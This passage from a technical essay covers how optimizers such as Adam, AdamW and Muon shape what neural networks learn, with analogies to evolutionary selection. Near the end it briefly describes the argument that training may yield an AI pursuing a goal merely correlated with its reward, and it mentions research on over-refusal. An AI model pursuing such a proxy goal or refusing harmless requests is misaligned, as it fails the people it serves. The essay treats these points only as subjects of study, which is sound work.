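In Adam, the effect can reverse. With very large batches, the memory multiplies a rough measure of sharpness by β₁/(1 − β₁) − β₂/(1 − β₂), and a negative value favours sharper regions. This factor is 9 − 999 = −990 at the default settings, but only −10 at β₂ = 0.95. Noise adds a contribution of the opposite sign, so with small batches a larger β₂ should favour flatter regions. The predicted switch occurs at a batch size of about 2 tr Σ/‖g‖², where g is the full gradient.

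Cattaneo and Shigida found the reversal in a small transformer trained until it overfitted, and again in a 280-million-parameter language model trained on about 25 billion tokens. Their derivation uses a single average noise-to-signal ratio for all parameters, so it predicts the direction of an effect better than exact thresholds. In Frank's scheme, β₂ belongs to the metric, β₁ affects the bias and the batch size sets the noise. Whether a longer memory in the metric leads to flatter or sharper regions depends on the noise.

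### Whether flatness explains generalization

A flat solution's loss changes little when its parameters change slightly, and many researchers expect the loss to change little between training data and new data as well. *Flatness and Generalization* (2026) reviews the evidence, including a large comparison that found a strong correlation between flatness and generalization in most cases.

The classic objection is that curvature depends on how a network represents a function. Suppose a network predicts uv times the input, the input and the correct answer are both 1, and the loss is half the squared error. The curvatures in u and v add up to 2 at u = v = 1 and to about 100 at u = 10 and v = 0.1, although the two networks give identical predictions for every input. *Fisher-Geometric Sharpness and the Implicit Bias of SGD toward Flat Minima* (2026) instead measures curvature relative to the Fisher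 matrix, and proves that SGD favours solutions that are flat in this sense if the noise covariance is proportional to the Fisher matrix.

Other evidence goes against the general claim. Mason-Williams and Mason-Williams (2025), in *A Function-Centric Perspective on Flat and Sharp Minima*, found that weight decay, data augmentation and even a method designed to seek flat minima often led to sharper solutions, and that these could generalize better. *Sharp Minima Can Generalize* (2025) separates two claims that researchers often combine, although either could be true without the other: that flat minima generalize better, and that gradient descent tends to find minima that occupy a large volume.

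Noise may not always affect the outcome. *Stochastic Gradient Descent in the Saddle-to-Saddle Regime of Deep Linear Networks* (2026) cites experiments in which convolutional networks and transformers that switched from high to low noise partway through training reached the same solution as networks trained with low noise throughout.

The drift is well supported when the noise has the right structure. The inference from flatness to generalization looks much weaker, and ξ having mean zero has no bearing on it.

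### Survival of the flattest

The ridge calculation carries over to a population almost unchanged, with the population's spread at one moment replacing a network's jitter over time. If fitness is e^U and the members have a Gaussian spread of variance V in x, the slope of log mean fitness with respect to y is −½a′V/(1 + aV). When aV is small, this reduces to the earlier formula with V in place of s².

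Mutation can also make a lower peak beat a higher one. Suppose fitness near a peak is r·e^(−½hx²), where r is the height and h the curvature. A population there has mean fitness r/√(1 + hV). Let two asexual populations, which do not interbreed, compete from a steep peak with r = 1.02 and h = 100 and a flat one with r = 1 and h = 1. Using the earlier formula for the balance between mutation and selection:

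| Variance added by mutation per generation | Mean fitness, steep peak | Mean fitness, flat peak | Winner |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.000001 | 1.015 | 0.9995 | Steep |
| 0.0001 | 0.970 | 0.995 | Flat |

Mutation has no preferred direction here, but it determines which population grows faster. If we track each population's share of the total, the whole change appears in the covariance term of the Price equation at both mutation rates. The prediction about which population grows faster comes from the added assumptions about the peaks and the mutation rate.

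Biologists call this effect survival of the flattest. Claus Wilke and colleagues reported it in 2001 using Avida, a virtual world in which short computer programs copy themselves with errors. According to *Validating viral quasispecies with digital organisms*, they evolved pairs of programs from a common ancestor, one at a high mutation rate and one at a low rate, and made each pair compete. The programs evolved at the high rate had lower fitness but tolerated mutations better, and they won once the mutation rate was high enough. *Fluctuating environments select for short-term phenotypic variation leading to long-term exploration* notes that researchers later extended the work to viruses that infect bacteria.

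*Self-replicating artificial neural networks give rise to universal evolutionary dynamics* describes a more recent simulation, in which neural networks copied themselves. Under a high mutation rate, the share of mutations that were lethal fell over time. Survival of the flattest predicts this, though the result is less direct evidence than a competition.

The effect does not always appear. In *Evolution of Functional Diversification within Quasispecies*, steep and flat populations of simulated replicators with similar overall replication rates competed, and the steep population won in all cases but one. In that case, the mutation rate was close to the level at which the steep population breaks down. *Critical Mutation Rate Has an Exponential Dependence on Population Size* shows that the changeover point also depends on population size.

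*The relationship between the error catastrophe, survival of the flattest* objects to contrasting the flattest with the fittest, because robustness is part of fitness at a high mutation rate and the flattest are therefore the fittest. This agrees with the Price equation, where fitness means actual growth. However, a network in training has no competitor, so its noise can't select a lower peak in this way. The drift in the ridge example needs a continuous path of equally good solutions.

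### Weight decay inside and outside Adam's rescaling

Weight decay raises a similar problem of attribution, but with Adam the first question is where the decay enters the update. As in the earlier Adam example, the metric rescales a penalty subtracted from U but does not rescale AdamW's decay.

If two weights of equal size have √v values of 0.1 and 10, the penalty pulls the first towards zero 100 times as hard as the second once Adam's averages have settled. The penalty therefore regularizes weights with large gradient variance less, as *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* points out. AdamW pulls both weights towards zero equally.

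Here Frank's notation marks a real difference between two algorithms that look alike, but it does not show which works better. Kosson, Messmer and Jaggi (2023), in *Rotational Equilibrium*, traced AdamW's advantage to how fast weights change direction. In an image-recognition network trained with the penalty, that speed differed between layers by a factor of about 30, while under AdamW all layers turned at similar speeds. AdamW's accuracy was about 0.5 percentage points higher, and forcing the layers to turn equally fast under the penalty roughly closed the gap.

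### The size at which weights settle

The long-run effect of decay depends on what the rest of the update does. Let w be a vector of weights and u the optimizer's update before multiplication by the learning rate:

w′ = (1 − ηλ)w − ηu

If u is perpendicular to w, Pythagoras' theorem gives

‖w′‖² = (1 − ηλ)²‖w‖² + η²‖u‖²

The length stops changing when the two sides have equal ‖w‖², which requires

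‖w‖² = η‖u‖²/(2λ − ηλ²) ≈ η‖u‖²/(2λ)

Decay alone would shrink the weights to zero, and perpendicular updates alone would make them grow forever. The equilibrium size belongs to neither.

Suppose η = 0.0002, λ = 0.1 and a typical entry of u has size 1. The typical weight then settles at √0.001, or about 0.032. Each step has a relative length of

η‖u‖/‖w‖ = √(2ηλ)

which is about 0.6% here. The size of ‖u‖ has cancelled out, so the learning rate and the decay coefficient alone determine how fast the weights turn. With momentum, successive updates overlap. Kosson and colleagues handle this by adding up everything that one gradient contributes to later steps, and they get the same equilibrium size for AdamW, with a slower turn per step.

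We also assume that u is perpendicular to w. Normalization layers, which rescale signals inside a network, can make this exactly true for the gradient. If changing the length of w does not affect the network's output, the loss has no slope along w. Random noise also makes updates perpendicular on average.

Measurements support the formula once training has run long enough. Kosson and colleagues found that layers unaffected by scale eventually turned at the predicted rate in an image network and a 124-million-parameter GPT-2 model. In *OPEN-1B* (2026), which documents the training of a language model, the query and key weights of the attention layers stopped growing at around 120–180 billion tokens, but the value weights grew throughout training.

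The assumption fails early in training. *Weibull Weight-Scale Parameter Evolution under AdamW Training Dynamics* (2026) found that updates pointing along the weights caused 88–94% of their initial growth in a 70-million-parameter model. The formula therefore predicts the size that some weights eventually reach, but not how they grow to it.

### Decay as control of the step size

If a network's output does not depend on the size of w, shrinking w cannot simplify the function the network computes, but it does make each later step larger relative to the weights. To test whether this explains decay's effect on training, Kosson and colleagues removed decay, held the weights at a fixed size and controlled their rate of turning directly. On CIFAR-10, accuracy was 92.2% with AdamW, 91.1% without decay and 92.4% with direct control. A translation model at first did far worse under direct control because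 its original decay had been too weak to reach equilibrium, but light tuning fixed this.

Liu, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *Effective Learning Rate Governs Loss Dynamics in Language Model Pretraining*, trained one language model with λ = 0.1 and another with no weight decay. They adjusted only the second model's learning rate so that η/‖w‖ matched at every step. The two loss curves differed by 0.0048 on average, less than the difference of 0.011 to 0.016 from changing the random seed in their reference model.

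In Frank's terms, the first run has a bias γ that shrinks the weights, and the second has γ = 0 and a different schedule for the metric M. Over a whole run, changing the metric can therefore have almost exactly the same effect as a bias, even though the two are separate terms at every step.

The match depends on the architecture. Across 26 comparisons with prescribed weight sizes, on models of up to a billion parameters, every average difference stayed below 0.005. Removing two features of the normalization raised the difference to 0.018 in one model, although one of the removals should have made the network less sensitive to the size of its weights. Liu and colleagues cannot yet explain why the match is so close.

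Weight decay can still affect training after it is turned off. The largest run in *Delayed Effects of Temporary Weight Decay in Muon Pretraining* (2026) applied decay to a 1.4-billion-parameter model only early in training. The weights were 12–16% as large as in a run without decay when the decay ended, and still only 60–66% as large at the end of training. In smaller runs, the relative steps also stayed larger than without decay until the end, though by less than the weight sizes alone would suggest. Since γ is zero for most of such a run, a list of the current terms would not include decay.

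### Setting decay for large models

If decay acts through the weights' size, an engineer could control that size directly. *Fantastic Pretraining Optimizers and Where to Find Them II* (Wen, Dang and colleagues, 2026) presents Hyperball, a method that keeps each weight matrix and its update at a fixed size. On models with 1.2 billion parameters, Muon with Hyperball reached the same loss as AdamW with fewer tokens, which the paper reports as a 20–30% speedup. The speedup for Muon with ordinary decay was about 10%. The theory behind Hyperball treats gradients as pure random noise, which Wen and colleagues acknowledge is an idealization. *Learning Rate Transfer in Normalized Transformers* (2026) also reports strong results without decay, in an architecture that normalizes its weights.

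Most large runs still use weight decay, and its best strength depends on the length of the run. *Power Lines* (2025) explains that AdamW's weights can be viewed as a moving average of past updates over about 1/(ηλ) steps, which is 50,000 steps at the settings above. If a run is made twice as long, halving λ and leaving η unchanged keeps the averaging period at the same fraction of the run.

Experiments on language models broadly fit this. In *Benchmarking Optimizers for Large Language Model Pretraining* (2025), a weight decay of 0.5 usually beat 0.1 in short runs but not in the longest runs, which used 16.8 billion tokens. *Logarithmic-time Schedules for Scaling Language Models with Momentum* (2026) found that, for a run of T steps, a decay proportional to 1/T worked across model sizes with the same constant. Letting the decay fall during the run worked better still.

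Weight decay does not help every parameter. According to *Selective Weight Decay Opens Two Mismatches* (2026), the designers of the language model OLMo 2 exempted its embedding table, which turns tokens into vectors, because decay shrank its values too much for stable training. *Weight Decay Improves Language Model Plasticity* (2026) found that decay also lowers the rank of attention matrices, meaning that they use fewer independent directions. Two models whose loss curves agree may still differ in such respects.

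### Regularization in evolving gene networks

Regularization has also led to predictions about evolution. *How evolution learns to generalise* (Kouvaris, Clune and colleagues, 2017) simulated gene networks in which a matrix of interactions turns an embryonic pattern of gene activity into an adult one. Fitness depended on how close the adult pattern was to a target. In the main experiments, the target switched every 20,000 generations among three patterns from a family of eight. All eight combined the same modules in different ways, like insects with or without wings and antennae.

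After 9 million generations, Kouvaris and colleagues froze the interactions, started the network from 5,000 random embryonic patterns and counted the adult patterns that developed. The network would produce only the three old targets if it had just memorized them, but all eight if it had generalized.

Machine learning suggested that a cost on connections should help. They defined fitness as

benefit − λ × cost

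where the cost was either the average squared strength of the connections (an L2 penalty) or their average absolute strength (L1). The pull of an L2 penalty fades as a connection weakens. An L1 penalty pulls equally hard at any strength, so it can remove weak connections altogether.

Without a penalty, the match to all eight patterns improved at first and then got worse, while the match to the three targets kept improving. This is the usual course of overfitting. The L2 penalty made new patterns more common but left one of the eight missing. With the L1 penalty, the networks produced all eight patterns and adapted fastest to new targets.

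Noise in the targets helped about as much as L2, but only delayed the overfitting. Kouvaris and colleagues cite a theorem that training with noise is equivalent to an L2-type penalty. The theorem may not apply directly here, because the benefit is linear in the target, so mean-zero noise leaves average fitness unchanged. The noise must work by sometimes letting through mutations that are harmful on average.

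The result depended on the assumption that future environments would recombine the modules of past ones. Connections between modules then reflected coincidences in the three targets, so removing them did no harm. If the modules had depended on one another, the L1 penalty could have removed useful connections. The penalty's strength also mattered, since the network learned nothing at λ = 0.4.

The test has other limits. Kouvaris and colleagues chose the noise level that gave the best results, and they judged generalization against the full family of patterns, which was not available during evolution. They also represented the population as a single average genotype and kept each mutation that raised its fitness. The simulations show that selection can produce this kind of generalization, but they contain no data from real organisms.

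The connection cost also belongs in a different place from weight decay in Frank's table. It is part of fitness, so it belongs to the force, and the metric multiplies it just as it multiplies a penalty inside Adam. In a real population, a connection that did not vary between individuals would not respond to the cost. A closer counterpart of AdamW would be a tendency for offspring to inherit weaker connections than their parents, whatever the effect on fitness. The simulation could not distinguish the two because mutations had the same range for every connection.

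## Whether the terms predict what a trained network becomes

Engineers want to know more about a network than its loss, such as whether it can handle blurred images or refuses harmless requests. The Price equation looks suited to such questions because biologists use it to predict traits that selection doesn't act on directly, like leg length in the earlier body-size example.

### Side effects of a training step

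A forum post, *Price's equation for neural networks*, carries this method over to networks. Let z be any property that changes smoothly with the parameters, such as the probability of a particular answer. A small step of gradient ascent on performance U changes z by about

Δz ≈ ∇z·Δθ = η∇z·∇U

The inner product ∇z·∇U takes the place of the genetic covariance between trait and fitness. If we made many copies of a network and added an independent random number with small variance s² to each parameter, the covariance of z and U across the copies would be about s²∇z·∇U. To first order, a single network with learning rate η therefore responds like a population of such copies with s² = η and fitness proportional to e^U.

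Take a network with two parameters, u and v. Its answer to a training question is uv, the correct answer is 3, and U = −½(uv − 3)². We want to predict its answer to a second question, z = u². At u = 1 and v = 2, the gradients are ∇U = (2, 1) and ∇z = (2, 0), so their inner product is 4.

| Learning rate | Predicted change in z | Actual change in z |
|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 0.04 | 0.0404 |
| 0.1 | 0.40 | 0.44 |
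| 0.5 | 2.0 | 3.0 |

The forecast works only if the step is small enough for ∇z to stay nearly constant. The error here is 4η². *Discern Truth from Falsehood* (2026) uses a similar formula to study over-refusal, in which a language model that has learned to decline harmful requests also declines harmless ones. The formula's error term also grows with η² and with the squared size of the gradient of the model's outputs.

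The post assumes exact gradients and plain gradient descent. For other optimizers, the chain rule gives Δz ≈ ∇z·(Mf + b + ξ), and the metric M can reverse a side effect. For example, at the same starting point, gradient descent raises the property z = u − 1.5v by η(2 − 1.5) = 0.5η. Sign descent raises both u and v by η, which lowers z by 0.5η.

The metric also affects how fast rare behaviour spreads. The post describes a hypothetical agent that approaches juice with probability p and is rewarded for doing so. A comment under the post corrects the original guess for the agent's sensitivity to training from p(1 − p) to p²(1 − p)² in the simplest case, where p is a logistic function of a single parameter. Learning is then about 640 times slower at p = 0.01 than at p = 0.5. If p is instead the share of a population that carries a favoured gene, selection raises it at a rate proportional to p(1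 − p), which is only about 25 times lower at p = 0.01 than at p = 0.5. The natural gradient would give the network the population's rate, because it divides by the parameter's Fisher information, p(1 − p), and so removes one of the two factors.

These forecasts follow from the chain rule and the optimizer's update. The FMB split sorts the contributions to Δz, but their values come from computing the gradients.

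### From one step to a whole run

To forecast a whole run from its starting point, we need to know how the gradients change during training. The simplest assumption is that they stay constant. The neural tangent kernel is the inner product of the gradients of the network's outputs for two inputs. If this kernel stays fixed, training is equivalent to kernel regression, a standard statistical method that gives the final predictions without training the network.

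In *A Kernel-Based View of Language Model Fine-Tuning*, Malladi, Wettig and colleagues (2022) tested this on RoBERTa-base, an older language model, using 14 language tasks with 16 or 64 examples per label. On 12 tasks, kernel regression consistently came close to the results of fine-tuning. On 8 of those, training also behaved as the theory requires, judged by thresholds they set by hand. With 16 examples per label, kernel regression reached 88.3% accuracy on a sentiment task, compared with 89.0% for fine-tuning, but only 56.0% on sorting questions by type, compared with 80.3%. They suggest that the prompt caused the larger gap, because it was just a single colon. A good prompt makes a task resemble pretraining, so the parameters need to change only slightly.

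This predicts the end of a run from its start, but it depends on the extra assumption that the gradients stay fixed during training. *Linearization Explains Fine-Tuning in Large Language Models* (2026) finds that regularized fine-tuning stays within this regime. *Issues with Neural Tangent Kernel Approach to Neural Networks* (2025) lists what the full theory requires, including infinitely wide layers, parameters that barely change and SGD as the optimizer. According to *Divergence of Empirical Neural Tangent Kernel in Classification Problems* (2025), the kernel converges to a fixed limit in very wide networks for regression, but diverges in classification.

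Predicting the side effects of training may require weaker assumptions. *Learning Dynamics of Deep Learning* (2025) assumes only that the ranking of how strongly examples influence one another stays roughly stable. *Why Reinforcement Fine-Tuning Enables MLLMs Preserve Prior Knowledge Better* (2025) cites evidence for this in the fine-tuning of language models, and uses the one-step formula to study forgetting.

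Adam needs a different kernel because its metric changes with the gradient. Malladi and colleagues derive one for early training, when Adam acts much like sign descent. Unlike a covariance, this kernel is not symmetric. For example, if two inputs have output gradients (3, 1) and (1, −1), training on either one with plain gradient descent influences the other in proportion to 3 − 1 = 2. Under sign descent, training on the second influences the first by 3 − 1 = 2, but training on the first influences the second by 1 − 1 = 0.

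Accounting for Adam's metric did not clearly improve the forecasts. On the question-type task with 16 examples per label, Adam reached 79.6%, a symmetric version of the sign-based kernel reached 58.1%, and the asymmetric kernel, which should be more accurate in theory, reached only 22.7%. That low score may be due to an unusual solver. On most tasks the two kernels differed little.

### An exact account of a finished run

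Averaging ∇z along a step, instead of using its starting value, removes the small-step error. In the two-parameter example with η = 0.5, u moves from 1 to 2, so the average of 2u is 3. Multiplying this average by the change in u, which is 1, gives the actual change in z of 3.0.

In *ExPLAIND*, Eichin, Du and colleagues (2025) do this at every step of an AdamW run. They divide the network's final output into its initial output, the contributions of gradients and the contributions of weight decay. Frank counts momentum as bias, but they trace it to the training examples that produced the past gradients. When they approximated the average with 100 points per step, the sums reproduced every classification by three small networks. With 10 points, agreement fell to 74.8% for a transformer that had learned addition modulo 113.

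That transformer showed grokking, in which a network first memorizes its training data and generalizes much later. Its training accuracy was nearly perfect by about step 800, but its accuracy on new sums reached 100% only at step 1,939. The contributions of gradients and weight decay grew together and peaked near step 1,700, after which weight decay dominated. The breakdown by layer suggested that the middle layers had built a general mechanism and that the outer layers then aligned with it. To check this, Eichin and colleagues transplanted the attention layer and the first linear layer into an otherwise random network, which generalized within 200 steps and skipped the memorization phase.

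So an additive split of training updates can lead to a correct prediction about a new network. However, the split came from AdamW's equations, the useful clue was the layer rather than the type of term, and the analysis needed a finished training run. The method also scales to some extent. Using 37 checkpoints of EuroLLM, a 1.7-billion-parameter language model, it reproduced an average loss change of about 0.0006 to within 0.0000001. Momentum's contribution kept changing sign between measurements. Eichin and colleagues don't offer the scores as causal explanations. In tests of how individual training examples affect a network, the scores did about as well as one existing method and slightly worse than another.

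### When the metric selects the solution

If the loss has a single minimum and the optimizer reaches it, M affects only the speed. Large networks usually have many solutions that fit the training data. The simplest case is a model that predicts θ₁x₁ + 2θ₂x₂ and has one training example, with x₁ = x₂ = 1 and a correct answer of 5. Every point on the line θ₁ + 2θ₂ = 5 fits perfectly. Starting from zero with small steps, different optimizers stop at different points:

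| Optimizer | Final parameters | Prediction for x₁ = 1, x₂ = 0 |
|---|---|---|
| Gradient descent | (1, 2) | 1 |
| Gradient descent with momentum | (1, 2) | 1 |
| Sign descent | (1.67, 1.67) | 1.67 |

For a linear model with squared error, a fixed M and no weight decay, the solution is the perfect fit that minimises ΔθᵀM⁻¹Δθ, where Δθ is the total movement from the start. Momentum doesn't change this solution, because all the gradients point along the same line. The same quantity appears in Frank's argument for Mf. M therefore predicts an outcome in this case, but the prediction depends on the linear model and the constant metric, and the law guarantees neither.

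Pascanu, Lyle and colleagues (2025) argue in *Optimizers Qualitatively Alter Solutions And We Should Leverage This* that the optimizer matters in much the same way for nonlinear networks. They say that the architecture determines which functions a network can represent, while the optimizer helps determine which of those functions training can reach. They want researchers to design optimizers based on the solutions the optimizers produce as well as their speed.

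One example uses the metric M = η·diag(|θ|^β). With β = 1, a weight of size 1 moves 100 times as far as a weight of size 0.01 with the same slope. Small weights therefore tend to stay small, and an engineer can later delete them with little effect on the network's performance. For small steps, this is equivalent to writing each weight as the signed square of another number and using ordinary gradient descent. Earlier experiments had shown that such rewriting produces sparse networks, though it slows training and needs careful tuning. The split is unambiguous here because M depends on the parameters and not on the current gradient. But researchers predicted the sparsity by studying how the rewritten parameters move, before anyone had stated the FMB law.

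Pascanu and colleagues also tested whether a full-matrix metric reduces forgetting. They trained small networks on three scrambled versions of MNIST (a standard set of handwritten digits), one after another. Networks trained with Shampoo forgot less of the earlier versions than those trained with SGD or AdamW from the same starting points. In a second test, they trained the network on one pair of digits at a time. Shampoo retained some accuracy on earlier pairs, while Adam ended with high accuracy only on the last pair. Lowering Adam's learning rate didn't help.

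They acknowledge the objection that rewriting the parameters can achieve anything a new optimizer can. They answer that changing the optimizer is sometimes easier, especially for a large pretrained model whose architecture is already fixed.

### Gradient descent, Adam and Muon compared

*To Use or not to Use Muon* (Dragutinović, Zhang and Ranganath, 2026) gives the clearest demonstration that the metric can change what a network learns. The paper's network had seven input formats and seven output formats, all sharing one hidden layer. The task was always to turn each of four numbers into a particular vector. Training covered only 14 of the 49 combinations of input and output format.

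Networks trained with SGD and a simplified Muon, without momentum, both fitted the training data perfectly. The SGD network also did well on combinations absent from that data, but the Muon network did poorly. The SGD network's hidden layer used about four independent directions, the minimum for the task, while the Muon network's used many more.

The explanation comes from a theory of two-layer linear networks whose weights start near zero. Gradient descent learns strong patterns first, taking time proportional to 1/s for a pattern of strength s. Simplified Muon learns all patterns at the same speed, so it finishes weaker ones sooner, in time proportional to √s. If two patterns have strengths 4 and 1, gradient descent takes a quarter as long to learn the stronger one as the weaker one, while simplified Muon takes twice as long. Learning patterns in sequence may lead the network to learn a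 shared rule before it has the capacity to memorize separate cases.

A small transformer with the full version of Muon gave a similar result. It learned to count around a cycle of eight numbers in steps of 1, 2, 3, −1 and −3. After training with SGD, but not with Muon, it could also count in steps of −2 almost as well as in steps of 2. But Muon wasn't always worse. When every training image of a digit also contained a pixel that indicated which digit it was, networks trained with SGD relied on the pixel less than those trained with Muon if it was dim, but more if it was bright.

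Ruan, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Muon Learns More Robust and Transferable Features than Adam*, reported more favourable results on larger networks. They trained two image networks on ImageNet, and GPT-2 models with 124 million and 354 million parameters on web text. Networks trained with Muon had the best average results on corrupted images and misspelled text. Their image features also worked as well as or better than those from Adam and SGD on four other classification tasks. After fine-tuning, the language models pretrained with Muon did better than those pretrained with Adam, even though all of them were fine-tuned with Adam.

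They also measured effective rank, roughly the number of independent directions that a network's internal signals use:

| Network | SGD | Adam | Muon |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vision transformer | 3.39 | 1.86 | 6.88 |
| GPT-2, 124 million parameters | – | 11.12 | 16.00 |

Each optimizer had the same training budget in these experiments, so some of Muon's advantage could come from reaching a lower loss. Ruan and colleagues show in theory that, for a one-layer classifier with related classes, simplified Muon separates the correct answer from the closest wrong one by a wider average margin than simplified Adam at every level of loss. It also has a higher effective rank.

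High rank accompanied memorization in the experiments of Dragutinović and colleagues but better transfer in those of Ruan and colleagues. Pascanu and colleagues found that Shampoo lowered the rank, although Shampoo without averaging makes the same update as Muon without momentum. The networks, tasks and stopping rules all differed between the studies. Knowing that M is a full matrix is evidently not enough to predict even the direction of the effect. The theorems predict the direction in specific cases, using each algorithm's equations and strong assumptions about the network and data.

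The optimizer used in pretraining may also affect later training. *Optimizer-Model Consistency* (2026) reports that full fine-tuning causes less forgetting when it uses the same optimizer as pretraining. The same M can therefore cause different amounts of forgetting in fine-tuning, depending on the pretraining optimizer.

### Where optimizers end up alike

Careful tuning removes much of the difference in loss between optimizers. *Fantastic Pretraining Optimizers and Where to Find Them* (Wen, Hall and colleagues, 2025) compared ten optimizers on language models. The fastest all used full-matrix preconditioners, but their speedup over AdamW fell from 1.4 times at 0.1 billion parameters to 1.1 times at 1.2 billion. Rankings could also change during a run, so comparisons partway through were unreliable. *Benchmarking Optimizers for Large Language Model Pretraining* still found noticeable gaps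 in final loss between well-tuned optimizers at 720 million parameters, with the recent AdEMAMix and MARS ahead of the rest.

The experiment with 49 combinations shows that equal losses don't guarantee equal behaviour. Networks with different losses can also perform similarly. In *Deriving Decoder-Free Sparse Autoencoders from First Principles* (2026), Adam reached a loss nearly 50% lower than SGD's at the same learning rate, yet simple classifiers using the learned features had almost the same accuracy, 93.1% and 93.5%. In the fine-tuning experiments of Malladi and colleagues, SGD and Adam finished within 4 percentage points of each other on every task.

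Two networks can look alike on one measure and different on another. *Convergent Evolution* (2026) trained 300-million-parameter language models with AdamW and Muon and examined how they represent numbers. A frequency analysis gave nearly identical results for both optimizers in three architectures, with peaks at periods of 2, 5 and 10. A stricter measure of how the representations are arranged in space gave results that depended on the optimizer, but neither optimizer was better across all the architectures.

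It seems that optimizers can change the solution a network learns, most clearly when the training data does not determine the answer to an important question. The FMB law is compatible with optimizers reaching either different or similar solutions, so neither result is evidence for or against it.

### A limit on AdamW's largest weight

Weight decay leads to a more exact prediction. Xie and Li (2024) proved in *Implicit Bias of AdamW* that if AdamW converges, no parameter ends up larger than 1/λ in absolute value, and the final point satisfies the first-order conditions for minimizing the loss within that limit. The proof requires exact gradients, β₁ ≤ β₂, and a learning rate that never rises and whose sum over all steps is infinite.

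Sign descent shows why. With weight decay, each parameter changes by

Δθ = −η·sign(slope) − ηλθ

If the parameter settles, the two parts must cancel on average. The average sign lies between −1 and 1, so λθ does too. Each parameter ends either where its slope is zero or at the limit, where λθ is 1 or −1, because a nonzero slope has a sign of exactly 1 or −1 and the update pushes the parameter to the limit. Most of the proof shows that Adam's average update also stays between −1 and 1.

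For example, let the loss be ½(θ₁ − 3)² + ½(θ₂ − 0.5)², with λ = 1. AdamW should end at (1, 0.5), because it caps the first parameter and does not shrink the second. Adding the penalty to the loss instead halves both parameters, giving (1.5, 0.25). The final solution therefore depends on whether weight decay is inside or outside the metric. Frank's notation records that position, but the value of the cap comes from the bound on Adam's update.

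Xie and Li tested the limit on a small two-layer transformer, using exact gradients and λ = 1 or 2. At three settings of β₁ and β₂, the largest weight stayed within about the predicted limits, 1 for λ = 1 and 0.5 for λ = 2. Under Adam without decay, it kept growing. The limit did not hold at the default settings of 0.9 and 0.999. This is consistent with the theory, because when ηλ is greater than 1 − β₂, a long memory in v can keep the updates too large for many steps.

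The limit probably has little effect in large runs. With λ = 0.1, the limit is 10, about 300 times the typical weight of 0.032 in the earlier equilibrium calculation. Xie and Li also doubt that weights reach the limit when gradients are noisy, because noise makes Adam's average update much smaller than 1.

### The averaged path of an oscillating optimizer

Cohen and colleagues predict more than the endpoint. Their central flows describe the smoothed path of an optimizer that oscillates, as gradient descent does once the largest curvature S reaches 2/η. Suppose the parameters bounce back and forth around their average position, with a displacement that has mean zero and variance σ². As on the ridge in the earlier noise example, the bouncing adds a push towards lower curvature, so the smoothed path follows

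dθ/dt = −η(∇L + ½σ²∇S)

Here, though, the optimizer generates the oscillation itself. The remaining problem is to find σ². Cohen and colleagues use an observation from experiments: when the curvature would otherwise keep rising, it stays near 2/η. Only one value of σ² holds it there:

σ² = −2∇S·∇L/‖∇S‖²

Suppose the downhill direction −∇L is (3, 1) and ∇S is (2, 0), so the curvature rises with the first parameter. Then σ² = 2 × 6/4 = 3. The push towards lower curvature cancels the 3 units of movement in the first parameter, so the path follows (0, 1), the part of the downhill movement that leaves the curvature unchanged.

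In a vision transformer trained on part of CIFAR-10, this path stayed close to the real training path, while a path that ignored the oscillations drifted away. The formula also predicted how large the oscillations would be. The same reasoning gives a version for several oscillating directions. Corresponding flows for RMSProp also predicted its smoothed loss curves.

Central flows show why it is hard to predict a training run from its FMB terms. Gradient descent with exact gradients has M = ηI, b = 0 and ξ = 0 at every step. Its smoothed path nevertheless contains the additional movement −½ησ²∇S, which would count as bias if we treated the smoothed path as the process. The single-step terms do not give the size of this bias. Calculating it requires the gradient of the curvature and the observation that the curvature stays at 2/η. Computing the flow also requires following the loss along the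 whole path, so the flow is more useful for explaining a run than for reducing the computation needed to find its outcome.

### A test that the law could fail

Frank's equation is an identity, so it is always true, but we could test whether its four terms are useful to measure. The test would have to use an incomplete record of them. Adding up every Mf, b and ξ gives the final parameters exactly, so a complete record would predict everything about the network even if the terms weren't useful to measure.

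A fair test might train several hundred small networks on the same data with many different optimizers, and stop each at the same training loss. The experimenters would fix a rule for splitting every update in advance, including the awkward cases of Adam and Muon. From the first tenth of each run, they would then calculate a short list of summaries:

- how unevenly M scales different directions
- what share of the movement comes from b, and whether it points along f
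- how large ξ is compared with Mf

Experimenters would use the terms to predict a property that cannot be inferred from the loss, such as accuracy on corrupted images or on combinations of formats missing from the training data. They would compare this forecast with one based on an equally short list of quantities from existing optimizer theory, such as the largest curvature, the noise in the gradients and the size of each step relative to the weights. Both forecasts should be tested on optimizers that were not used to fit them. For example, experimenters could fit them to gradient descent and Adam, then test them on Muon.

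If the four terms predicted no better than the rival list, the law would fail as a guide to what to measure. The earlier pair of language models, trained with and without weight decay, suggests that the four terms would predict poorly. The two loss curves nearly matched although M and b differed throughout. Summaries of M and b would therefore separate the runs, while the relative step size would correctly group them.

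## What the shared form shows in arguments from evolution to AI training

Some writers treat human evolution as a preview of AI training. Natural selection favoured genes that left more copies of themselves, but few people set out to do the same. They want things that used to go along with reproduction, such as sex and sweet food, and they still want them when they use contraception or drink sugar-free cola. By analogy, a training process that rewards one thing may produce an AI that pursues something merely correlated with it.

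Critics reply that evolution builds a brain that learns and the rewards that guide its learning, rather than building a mind directly. A person comes to like ice cream, for example, by eating it. On this view, training is more like learning within a lifetime than like evolution. A common update equation might seem to settle the dispute by showing that selection and gradient descent are the same process.

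### When selection takes a gradient step

The AI safety researcher Oliver Sourbut worked out conditions under which selection behaves like noisy gradient ascent. In the simplest model, one parent has a genome x (a list of real numbers) and a performance U(x). It produces an exact clone and a mutant x + δ, and one of the two becomes the next parent. The mutant's chance of becoming the next parent rises with its advantage, U(x + δ) − U(x). A step is the change in the genome when a mutant eventually becomes the next parent.

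For a very small mutation δ, the advantage is δ·∇U. Mutations are equally likely in every direction, so each mutant to one side of the gradient has an equally likely mirror image on the other side with the same advantage, and their sideways movements cancel on average. Uphill and downhill movements don't cancel, because uphill mutants win more often, so the average step points along the gradient.

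Suppose performance rises by 2 per unit of the first of two parameters and does not depend on the second. Four equally likely mutations each raise or lower one parameter by 0.1, and a mutant with advantage ΔU wins with probability 1/(1 + e^(−ΔU)). The mutant that raises the first parameter then wins 55% of its contests, the one that lowers it wins 45%, and the two that change the second parameter win 50%. Averaged over the winners, the first parameter rises by 0.005 and the second stays the same.

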